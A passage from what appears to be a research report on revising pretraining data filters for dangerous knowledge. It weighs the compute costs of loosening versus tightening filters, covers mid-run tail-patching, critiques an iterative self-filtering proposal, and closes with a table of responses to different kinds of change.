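If the second group is empty, the new filter is simply looser, and the developer can continue training on the returned documents with some replay of the retained data. The developer can still truthfully claim that the model never trained on the documents the new filter removes, because every document in F_new was also in F_old. Experiments by Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that the model's general ability would be close to that of a retrained model, although they didn't test this kind of change.

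The figures in *Deep Ignorance* allow a rough estimate of how much training a filter revision takes. The strict filter removed 8.42% of the pretraining documents, while a classifier threshold of 50% would have removed 0.94%. Switching from the strict filter to that threshold returns about 7.5% of the documents, or 37 billion tokens if they are of average length. If a quarter of each batch is replay, the update takes about 50 billion tokens, 9% of a full run.

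Stability AI reportedly fine-tuned version 2.1 of its image generator Stable Diffusion from version 2.0, using data selected with a looser filter. If so, the approach is practical, but measuring how close the result came to retraining would require a version trained from scratch under the looser filter.

Tightening a filter is harder than loosening it because the model has already learned from the documents the stricter filter would remove, and neither further training nor unlearning reliably removes what it learned. If the standard is that the model must lack that knowledge, only a new training run meets it, unless the documents entered training late or the developer trained the model in separable parts.

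This difference in compute favours starting with a strict filter. If correcting an overly strict filter takes 9% of the compute of a full run and correcting an overly loose one takes a whole run, starting strict uses less compute on average unless the first correction is more than 11 times as likely to be needed as the second. The calculation leaves out any ability the model lacks until the filter is corrected, which may matter a great deal to biologists who use it. It also assumes that the developer would do a new run to fix a loose filter, whereas many would leave a small leak alone until the next model.

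Most revisions to a filter restore harmless documents that the old version removed by mistake and remove dangerous ones that it missed. The developer can return the harmless documents immediately. For the dangerous ones, it can suppress what the model learned and filter its outputs until the next full training run, which can use the tighter filter. This is a reasonable compromise for a company that keeps its weights private, but it gives much weaker protection once anyone can download and fine-tune them.

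### Changing the filter during a run

A safety team has time to find a mistake during a long pretraining run. Reflection AI prepares its data so that it can change the mixture partway through, which it calls tail-patching. The company fixes the order of all the training text in advance and records which document each piece came from. When new data arrive, it leaves the part already used unchanged and rebuilds only the rest. It relaunched Beam's run with such a patch for the last 20% of the steps.

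Tail-patching works well for loosening a filter, since the developer can add the returned documents to the remaining training text. When the filter is tightened, tail-patching stops the model from learning more from the unwanted documents but doesn't remove what it has already learned from them. By the rough formula based on Rathi and Radford's late-filtering experiment, a filter that starts with 20% of training left would produce a slowdown of about 3x, compared with about 300x for one used throughout. In either case, the records let the developer look up when the model first trained on a document and whether an earlier checkpoint is clean.

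Beam also shows why a developer might put off a tighter filter. Reflection AI filtered its pretraining data for sexual content and personal information, and says it will add filters aimed at individual harms in future training. Pretraining took 21.9 days on 6,144 GPUs, or about 3.2 million GPU hours. Repeating it to add a biology filter would be expensive, whereas including the filter in the next model's pretraining would cost little beyond the filtering itself.

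### Filtering repeatedly

One proposal would have developers retrain more often. Young (2026), in *If It's Nice, Do It Twice*, suggests using each model to filter the data for the next:

1. Train a model on the current dataset.
2. Have it score every document against a written set of principles.
3. Remove the documents that score as too harmful.
4. Train a new model on the rest, and repeat.

Young expects a model trained on cleaner data to judge the remaining documents more accurately. Even if it is only as accurate as the previous model, and each round removes a fraction p of the remaining harmful documents, the share left after n rounds is (1 − p)ⁿ. If the first round instead removes 80% and the second removes half of the rest, together they remove 90%.

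The weak point is the assumption that a second round finds something new. A fixed filter such as a blocklist makes the same mistakes every time, so running it twice removes nothing more. A second round helps only if successive models make different mistakes, which they may not do if they were trained on almost the same text. Young acknowledges that returns may diminish, and that a model might even become worse at recognising harmful text once it has no examples to learn from.

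Young's mathematical guarantees offer little reassurance. One proof shows that the process must eventually stop, because a finite dataset can't keep shrinking forever. But a process that deleted every document would also stop. Another result says that the share of useful documents lost is at most

S × |B| / |U|

where S is the share of harmful documents removed, |U| is the number of useful documents and |B| is the number that are both useful and harmful. This limit is wrong in general. Take 1,000 useful documents and 100 harmful ones, with 20 that are both. If the filter removes exactly those 20, S is 0.2 and the formula allows a loss of 0.4%, but the real loss is 2%. The formula also ignores harmless documents that the filter removes by mistake.

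The method also takes a lot of compute. Scoring a token takes about two operations per parameter, compared with six for training, so having a full-size model read the whole dataset takes about a third as much compute as a training run. Five rounds of training and scoring would take nearly as much as seven training runs. In *Building Safer AI from the Ground Up*, Clarke (2024) had earlier proposed having existing language models check and rewrite training data, and estimated the cost at about 4.3% of that of training a model like GPT-3. Clarke intended the method for new models and conceded that retraining may not be feasible for every change.

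Neither author tested the effect on a trained model, so both ideas remain hypotheses. Young's proposal is affordable if done once per generation, using the current model to improve the filter for a successor that the company already plans to train. Young notes that Meta reportedly used Llama 2 to filter data for Llama 3. Researchers could test the larger claim by comparing two filters on the same documents, one built with a model trained on filtered data and the other with a model trained on unfiltered data. This requires only two models, and O'Brien and colleagues have already trained a suitable pair, though both may be too weak to judge documents well.

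### Matching the response to the change

For each kind of change, the table gives the response that needs the fewest resources among those likely to be adequate. The evidence is strongest for the rows where researchers have compared the listed response with a retrained model.

| Change | Least costly adequate response | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Add new facts or sources | Continued training with replay | Ibrahim and colleagues nearly matched retraining on average, with a large gap on MMLU |
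| Improve conduct | A short final stage of good examples, then tests after fine-tuning | Tice and colleagues found a larger gain than from filtering, part of which later training removed |
| Replace the tokenizer | Transfer the embeddings and continue training | Dagan and colleagues recovered nearly all programming ability within 50 billion tokens |
| Choose between new filters | Small models, annealing tests, then one full run | Magnusson and colleagues predicted about 80% of choices between datasets, but not for dangerous knowledge |
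| Loosen a filter | Continued training on the returned documents, with replay | Indirect, from Ibrahim and colleagues and the annealing variants of O'Brien and colleagues |
| Tighten a filter, weights kept private | Suppression and output filters now, the new filter in the next full run | Suppression lowers scores, but several studies reversed it with harmless training |
| Tighten a filter, weights to be released | Retraining from scratch | O'Brien and colleagues found that filtered models resisted relearning far longer than a suppressed one |
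| Remove a source used only in a late stage | Rewinding to the checkpoint before it | The result is the same as retraining by construction |
| Claim that a model never saw data used throughout training | Retraining from scratch | The claim concerns the model's history, which further training can't change |
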